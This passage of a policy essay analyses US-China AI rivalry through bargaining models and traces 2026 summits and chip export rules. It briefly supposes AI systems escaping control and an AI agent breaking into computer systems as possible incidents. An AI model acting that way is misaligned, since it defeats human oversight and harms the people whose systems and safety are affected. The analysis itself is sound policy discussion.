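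Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro (2021), in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances*, tested this reasoning in a nationally representative survey experiment about an imaginary dispute with China. Americans were more willing to accept China's demands when both its threats and its assurances were believable. Greater Chinese power made the threats more believable and the assurances less so, while a record of restraint made the assurances more believable. Governments may not behave like survey respondents, but the pattern fits some real cases. Iraq's foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, complained to UN weapons inspectors that his country had no guarantee against attack even if it complied. Libya gave up its nuclear programme after 2003, when Muammar Gaddafi had received assurances that Washington would not press for his removal, but the United States intervened against him in 2011.

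That record matters for MAIM because the United States would be making both the threats and the promises. If China expected sabotage even after accepting a limit, a threat would only give it a reason to hide its work. The United States would need to name the permitted activities as clearly as the forbidden ones and leave the permitted ones alone, even when sabotaging them looked advantageous.

Greedy states can offer assurances too. Hitler called the Sudetenland his last territorial demand in Europe, and Kydd and McManus use that crisis to discuss false assurances. According to Cebul and colleagues, Kydd and McManus's model makes assurances credible by assuming that leaders are punished at home for breaking public promises, which may not be true of a dictator. But threats had some effect on Hitler. *Modeling threats and promises* (2023), a study in the Journal of Peace Research, attributes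 his last-minute retreat from invasion in 1938 to a new belief that Britain, France and Czechoslovakia would resist. By 1939 his preferences were the same but his beliefs had changed. If this is right, the Munich agreement undid a threat that was beginning to work, which supports the popular lesson of appeasement more than the directive of May 1938 does.

### Preparing to survive a rival's success

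Mazarr bases his alternative to MAIM on a different forecast, in which superintelligence arrives gradually through many small advances, and in some fields long before others. No single moment would then give one country the chance to dominate the rest. He thinks the greater danger is a series of smaller shocks, such as engineered diseases, cyberattacks and AI systems that escape control.

He calls his strategy Resilient Equilibrium. Washington and Beijing would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and the United States would show restraint in using new capabilities. The United States would also improve its intelligence on Chinese AI, invest enough to avoid falling decisively behind, and make its society better able to withstand attacks and accidents. He considers this last element the most important, and it includes hiding, dispersing and defending AI facilities so that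 nobody could expect to destroy them in a first strike.

Mazarr argues that nuclear peace in the Cold War depended on each side's ability to retaliate after an attack, and that MAIM reverses this logic by making first strikes part of the system. The hidden and dispersed facilities he recommends would be harder for a rival to attack, but they would also be harder for inspectors to count, a drawback he does not discuss. If China copied the policy, American intelligence would have more trouble learning what China was building, and a later agreement to limit training would be harder to verify. Defences against hackers, backup power and stockpiles of medicine would not create this problem.

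Under Mazarr's policy, a frightened rival would have less reason to fear an attack, but it would still see heavy American spending on AI and might feel it had to keep up. A greedy rival could race without fear of sabotage, and only American progress and resilience would limit what it gained.

The main objection is that AI progress may not be gradual. If it is, a state that falls behind has time to respond, so resilience may be enough. But backup power stations would not protect a country against a rival that gained a decisive strategic advantage because AI began to improve itself quickly. Mazarr thinks the gradual path will be apparent enough to calm leaders, and he notes that neither government yet behaves as though a sudden shift were near. However, Anthropic reports a rapid rise in the share of its research that Claude leads, which could make a cautious government less sure.

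In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also want the United States to prepare for several possible futures rather than just one. It would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons, so that neither an attack nor a rival's breakthrough would be a disaster. The strategy does not try to win the race or slow it down.

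Like early warning of cheating, resilience reduces the harm from being exploited and so lowers the trust threshold for cooperation. A separate RAND analysis suggests that, in some plausible scenarios, even a modest advantage in resilience could let a country that loses the sprint to advanced AI pull ahead later. A state that believed this could accept more risk to cooperate.

Measures against a rival's weapons can threaten its security. Better missile defence would help the United States withstand a Chinese breakthrough, but it might also persuade Beijing that its nuclear deterrent was about to fail. The Rideout strategy would reduce what a greedy rival could gain from aggression, but a frightened rival might see the same preparations as cover for an American bid for dominance. Protecting hospitals and power grids carries much less of this risk than building new weapons to defeat a rival's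 forces.

### Calling off the race

Resilience limits the damage if a rival wins. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, argue that two closely matched countries should not run the AI race. They imagine a ten-mile race in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser is shot. It might make sense to run if you start half a mile from the finish and your opponent starts ten miles away, but two runners who are both at the starting line should agree to cancel the race.

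A country should race only if its chance of winning is above L/(W + L), where W is the value of winning, L is the harm from losing, and cancelling has a value of zero. If losing is three times as bad as winning is good, this threshold is 75%. Two evenly matched countries would then both do better to cancel, but if each wrongly believed it had an 80% chance of winning, both would race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, add that a country can influence whether its rival races. They describe those who favour racing as seeing a Prisoner's Dilemma, with illustrative payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 for mutual restraint, 2 for a mutual race and 0 for holding back alone. If the rival's choice were fixed, racing would always give the higher payoff. But if racing were certain to make the rival race, it would yield 2, while restraint would yield 3 if the rival also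 held back and 0 if it did not. Restraint would then be better on average if the rival held back more than two times in three. They stress that only the order of the payoffs matters, so the two-in-three threshold is not a finding about real governments.

Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory with an American and a Chinese chief executive, which the two governments would control equally and whose tax revenue they would split equally. If the laboratory stayed at the frontier, both countries would get the most powerful systems at the same time, so neither would gain a sudden military advantage. They would need to be sure that no secret laboratory was ahead of the joint one, but they would not have to monitor every weaker model.

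A frightened rival would have good reason to join a shared laboratory, but so would a greedy one that was level or behind, because it would gain access to the best methods and could use them in secret with its own chips. A breakup would do less damage than cheating during a one-sided pause, since both countries would leave with the same knowledge. But the country that was ahead when the laboratory opened could never recover its lead. The proposal is therefore most attractive when the two sides are nearly level, which is also when each may hope to pull ahead with one more effort. Sharing the most powerful systems does nothing by itself to make them safe.

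### Spending a lead

A country that is ahead could keep its lead through export controls and better security, then offer to use up that lead in a joint slowdown. It would stop AI development and work on safety if its rival also accepted a verified limit. The lead would protect it if the rival cheated.

The size of the lead determines how long the offer is safe. Suppose a state is 12 months ahead and wants to keep three months in reserve to notice a breach and respond. If its rival secretly continued at full speed, the state could pause for nine months. If inspections held any secret programme to a quarter of its normal speed, the state could pause for three years. The leaders are estimated to be six to eight months ahead of the best public models. With the same reserve, that lead would allow a pause of only three to five months if a rival worked at full speed.

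A greedy rival would probably accept the offer and try to catch up secretly, but its gains would be limited if the leader watched closely and resumed development in time. A frightened rival might welcome the slowdown once it began, but it would have more difficulty earlier, while the leader was still building its lead, because it would see the export controls long before it knew whether the offer was sincere.

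The leader may also change its mind about slowing down. Goldstein and Salib describe races with "momentum", in which each further step ahead is worth more than the one before. In their illustration, an AI advantage of 5% might raise a country's share of world output by 5 percentage points, while an advantage of 10% might raise it by 20. Giving up the second half of that lead would lose the country 15 points, and giving up the first half afterwards would lose it another 5. A leader would therefore be most reluctant to give up its lead when the lead was largest. Hendrycks and Khoja quote Amodei, who has written that "a temporary lead could be parlayed into a durable advantage". A rival aware of this would want the terms of the slowdown in writing before the lead grew, with a penalty that would still hurt the leader afterwards.

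### What strict reciprocity hides

Instead of choosing among these strategies, a state could copy its rival, answering restraint with restraint and racing with racing. Many scholars have recommended this because it rewards cooperation and seems to build trust. *Trust, cooperation, and the tradeoffs of reciprocity* (2024) presents a model in which these two benefits conflict. If a state punishes every breach, even a hostile rival has strong reasons to cooperate, so cooperation reveals little about a rival's intentions. Cooperation is better evidence of goodwill when the state responds less strictly, but hostile rivals will then cheat more often.

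Suppose a state thinks its rival is equally likely to be security-seeking or greedy, and a security-seeking rival always cooperates. A greedy rival also always cooperates under strict reciprocity, but cooperates one time in four under looser reciprocity.

| | Chance that the rival cooperates now | Trust after it has cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| **Strict reciprocity** | 100% | 50% |
| **Looser reciprocity** | 62.5% | 80% |

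Strict reciprocity is better if the state will always be able to punish cheating, because it then needs its rival only to behave well, whatever the rival's intentions. In AI, a rival might one day gain an advantage that let it ignore punishment. Looser reciprocity tells a state more about its rival's intentions before that point, but it allows some cheating. The state can accept this while the stakes are small and the rival's breakout time is long. A patient greedy rival may still behave well if it expects a much larger prize later, so looser reciprocity will mainly expose impatient ones.

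A state can tie its responses less closely to its rival's conduct by overlooking some minor breaches, or by keeping some defences in place even when the rival cooperates, as in the limited opposition that Yoder suggests. Keeping some defences is safer against a greedy rival, but a frightened one may conclude that nothing it does will satisfy the state. Overlooking a breach is riskier against a greedy rival but may reassure a frightened one, and it prevents a single misreading from starting a spiral.

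The likely replies of each type of rival are as follows.

| Strategy | Frightened rival | Greedy rival |
|---|---|---|
| **Mutual assured AI malfunction** | Races less if it believes the threat is narrow, otherwise hides its projects | Slows down while sabotage is likely to succeed |
| **Threat paired with an assurance** | Complies if it believes both | Complies unless the prize is very large |
| **Resilient Equilibrium** | Fears attack less, but tries to match American investment | Races freely, but gains less from attacking |
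| **AGI Rideout** | Worries about new weapons that could weaken its deterrent | Races freely, but gains less from a breakthrough |
| **Truce or joint laboratory** | Joins | Joins if level or behind, and may race in secret |
| **Spending a lead** | Worries while the lead grows, then accepts if it believes the offer | Accepts, then tries to catch up in secret |
| **Strict reciprocity** | Cooperates unless it misreads a move | Cooperates until it no longer fears punishment |

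## What Washington and Beijing signalled about AI in 2026

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met three times in 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, and each time their governments promised to cooperate on AI risks. That year Washington also tightened its controls on advanced chips, and Beijing threatened to retaliate. These events show how much two rivals can learn about each other's intentions from ordinary diplomacy, without sabotage threats, joint laboratories or verified limits.

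### From January to the Shenzhen meeting

Washington began the year with a concession on chip exports to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, had presumed refusal when reviewing applications to sell certain chips there. Its rule of 15 January, *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), has officials judge those applications case by case and caps the sales at half the volume sold in the United States.

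According to The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), the Beijing meetings of 14 and 15 May produced few major new deals. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) covers aircraft, farm goods, rare earths and a "constructive relationship of strategic stability", but not AI. China's foreign ministry made the formal announcement on AI, confirming on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to hold government talks on the subject, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Star's *Beijing says China, US should work together to promote AI governance* (2026) reported this alongside two disputes. The White House had accused Chinese entities of stealing American technology on an "industrial scale", and Beijing had blocked Meta from buying a Chinese-founded maker of AI agents.

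On 31 May, about two weeks after the summit, American officials issued guidance on chip exports. Suppliers need a licence to sell advanced chips to any company with a Chinese parent, even if the company is outside China (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026). Beijing criticised the guidance, but Liu (2026) reported that lawyers thought it mostly clarified existing rules.

The September summit went further. According to a fact sheet that the White House released late on 25 September, the two governments would hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and open a channel for reporting AI incidents (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces and extended their trade truce by two months (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set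 up a new AI safety*). Washington was still pressing Beijing to restore shipments of rare earths, metals that China had restricted in 2025 in response to American tariffs.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke in New York on 10 November about the upcoming US-China AI dialogue. He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, but warned against illusions about their differences, according to HeadTopics' *Scott Bessent Previews US-China AI Dialogue Ahead of Shenzhen Talks* (2026).

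Six days later the US Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries. Bessent's department and the National Security Council had directed it to write the rule. China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures on 17 November. The US Commerce Department formally published the rule on 19 November (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Advancing national security through technology leadership and vigilant export controls*). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen the same day.

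Beijing's account of that meeting called for joint work on AI risks and for keeping AI under human control, but did not mention chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act on its own in major military operations. In the same interview he called Chinese models "dangerous" and said American laboratories had to keep their lead as the best defence against them, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

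### How far the November rule reaches

The rule requires American suppliers to get a licence before selling advanced chips to data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips* puts the limit at about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips. Suppliers also need licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where Washington sees a higher risk of diversion. NDTV Profit's *China Threatens Countermeasures After US Shuts Its 'Rent-A-Chip' Loophole* lists exemptions, including recommendation systems for online shops and social media. Existing data centres have 90 days from the rule's effective date to obtain licences.

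EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the American government's measure of chip power. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100-equivalents. Under the assumptions in the earlier breakout example, a cluster of that size would need about 52 years to train a dangerous model. A company that rented just under the limit from each of many data centres would need far less time, if officials did not add the amounts together.

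The rule appeals to Washington because it lengthens China's breakout time without requiring Beijing's agreement. But it works only for American chips and gives China another reason to make its own. Bessent told CNBC that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chips they can buy under licence, because they were building a domestic supply. He thought that supply was probably "many years behind".

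### Sorting the moves

Most of these steps are cheap talk, costly signals, deterrence or denial (withholding something a rival needs to get ahead). The table shows how each type of rival would probably interpret the other side's steps.

| Step | Kind | Security-seeking rival | Greedy rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Looser chip licensing (US, January)** | Weak costly signal | Some relief, which Washington can withdraw | A chance to buy what is useful |
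| **AI dialogue and incident channel (both)** | Cheap talk until someone uses it | Worth trying | A free way to look responsible |
| **Chip guidance and remote-access rule (US)** | Denial | Evidence of a wish to hold it down | An obstacle to get around |
| **Threat of countermeasures (China)** | Deterrence | A reason to negotiate, or to fear dependence on China | A bluff to test |
| **Human control of military AI (both)** | Cheap talk | A shared interest in avoiding accidents | A promise nobody can check |

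The January rule comes closest to a costly signal, because selling chips strengthens a rival. But the sales also earned money for American companies, and officials could stop them at any time, so a greedy government might have made the same concession.

The incident channel could become more informative, because a government that reported a serious AI accident would be admitting a failure and revealing something about its systems, and a state hiding a dangerous programme would have more to lose by doing so. Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, told VOA that each government would first need a domestic system requiring its AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He suggested that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into computer systems in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the channel to cover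 serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closed a hospital. By the Shenzhen meeting, however, the two sides had agreed only in principle to explore a notification mechanism, according to The Straits Times.

The understanding on military AI is weaker still. It does not appear in any written statement from the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that the governments have yet to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough. A commander who approves a machine's recommendation in three seconds might satisfy the wording. Both armed forces also have reasons to reduce the human role. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's army wants AI to help it decide faster than its enemies. Frudd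 (2026) noted in *Bessent* that the Pentagon announced plans in September for an Autonomous Warfare Command.

China's Commerce Ministry said that the country would take countermeasures if Washington insisted "on going its own way", but hoped to return to consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The statement paired a threat with an assurance, as Kydd and McManus recommend. But the ministry named neither the countermeasures nor the change that would satisfy it, so Washington could not easily tell what compliance would bring. The agency published the rule two days later.

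A calculation with invented numbers illustrates why the friendly words probably changed few minds. Suppose Beijing thought it 50% likely that Washington was security-seeking. If 95% of security-seeking governments and 90% of greedy ones would agree to an incident channel, the agreement should raise that estimate only to 51%. If 60% of security-seeking governments and 80% of greedy ones would then issue the November rule, the estimate should fall to 44%. The unfriendly step can therefore outweigh the friendly one even if Beijing has no bias towards bad news. The rule is still only weak evidence of greed, because many frightened governments would also keep their best chips from a rival.

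### Whose signal was the chip rule?

The models treat a state as one player with one set of aims, which leaves out the controversy and internal disagreement surrounding the November rule. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had just resigned over an affair with a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of working for Chinese intelligence, a report that China rejects. Rush Doshi, who advised President Biden on China, attributed the rule to that controversy. Bessent had also complained publicly that the Commerce Department was slow to act against a Singapore company. Asked about the disagreement, Trump said there were "two different views", one friendlier and one more confrontational, and that both were acceptable.

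Some Chinese observers drew a similar conclusion. Chen Hong of East China Normal University, quoted in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips*, blamed domestic pressure and power struggles between departments. According to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, officials in Beijing had therefore decided that a good relationship with Trump himself was their best protection. Xi met him at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader.

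If a scandal produced the rule, it reveals less about American aims than a deliberate strategy would. But American assurances would also be less reliable, since another scandal could produce another rule. Trump told Xi there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge", which does not cover what happens after they leave office. Analysts already expected the Congress that takes office in January to press for stricter controls.

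### Four readings of the rivalry

Dario Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, proposed outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of development, and international cooperation. Amodei wants to slow development but preserve the American lead, so that authoritarian states do not build the most powerful AI first. His position is consistent if one believes that the United States is security-seeking and that China may not be.

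Beijing has no reason to start from that belief. If China is six months behind and both countries halve their pace, China will take twelve months instead of six to reach today's American level, and the United States will still be ahead. A security-seeking China could refuse such a slowdown because it feared how Washington would use its lead, and a greedy China could refuse because it wanted the lead for itself. Beijing's rejection of calls to slow down, which Leia Wang attributes to suspicion of American dominance, is therefore poor evidence of whether China is security-seeking or greedy.

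The Chinese government accepts talks on risk but rejects limits on the speed of AI development. On speed, its position is closer to Trump's than either is to Amodei's. Trump said after Shenzhen that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations", but not any that would destroy trillions of dollars of value.

Liu Chong, of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a state-backed think tank in Beijing, proposes a minimum framework between the two countries. Neither side would need to trust the other much to accept it. It could include the incident channel and the human-control understanding, neither of which requires the United States to give up its lead or China to stop catching up. Chris McGuire, a former American official, thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear. A framework limited to accidents, however, does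 nothing about the danger that one side gains a decisive strategic advantage.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) reject even talks on limits in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, written for the National Institute for Public Policy. They argue that China wants AI arms control because it intends to cheat, knowing that American companies will obey the law, and because it is behind and gains if everyone else slows down while it speeds up. They recommend that the United States deny China chips, manufacturing tools, software and cloud access as broadly as possible. They cite estimates that the American and allied hold on these inputs will have a half-life of five to ten years.

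Dodge and Hochberg's claim that China gains by slowing others makes sense given China's incentives, but it does not fit well with Beijing's refusal to endorse a slowdown. They could answer that Beijing prefers subtler means, and they describe its proposed World AI Cooperation Organization as a way to spread technology to China and burden the AI leader with regulation. However, the agreements reached in 2026 did not slow anyone's AI development.

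The claim that China would cheat rests on its conduct under trade agreements and on German and Soviet violations of arms treaties. That is a good reason to insist on verification. Dodge and Hochberg think verification is nearly impossible because inspectors cannot count computing time, model weights or engineering talent. Yet their own policy includes controlling chips already in circulation, which would require much of the same tracking. (They disclose that Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote the section containing these arguments.)

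### Evidence that would separate the readings

Dodge and Hochberg predict that a greedy China would accept a slowdown and cheat, so a Chinese offer to join one would not show whether China is greedy or frightened. Whether China accepts checks would be more informative. Counting new chips at the factories that make them reveals little of military value, so a frightened China would have few security reasons to refuse it, while a China planning a secret programme would have a strong reason to refuse. Likewise, if American officials refused equivalent counting of their own chips, Beijing could reasonably doubt that they wanted mutual restraint.

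The incident channel offers a smaller test of either government's good faith. Reporting an accident that the other side could not have discovered would be better evidence than passing on news it had already read in the press. A long silence after such an accident became public would be evidence against good faith.

Washington could also learn from easing a control, but January's concession was a poor test. China ordered few H200s, which is consistent with both a frightened state that wants to avoid dependence and an ambitious one that wants its own industry, but not with a rival that seizes whatever it is offered. Washington then tightened other controls before anyone could see whether Beijing would relax anything in return. In a cleaner test, Washington would ease one narrow restriction for a fixed period, state the response it expected, and leave the other rules alone. The two governments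 already bargain this way over tariffs. They have agreed to cut duties on about $30 billion of goods in each direction, but had not set a starting date by the Shenzhen meeting.

Beijing needs to know whether Washington would ease its controls if China behaved well. The controls would look like deterrence if they eased after China met a stated condition. If they tightened regardless of what China did, as they mostly did in 2026, even a peaceful American government would seem to be trying to keep China down.

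AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026) reports Trump's statement that Xi will attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December. The trade truce runs until 10 January 2027, and the 90 days allowed to existing data centres cannot end before mid-February, so both sides have time to bargain before the rule takes full effect. If Beijing retaliates but stops once Washington softens the rule, it will have behaved like a state defending its position. If it keeps the concession and raises its demands, as Hitler did in September 1938, the case for treating it as greedy will be much stronger.
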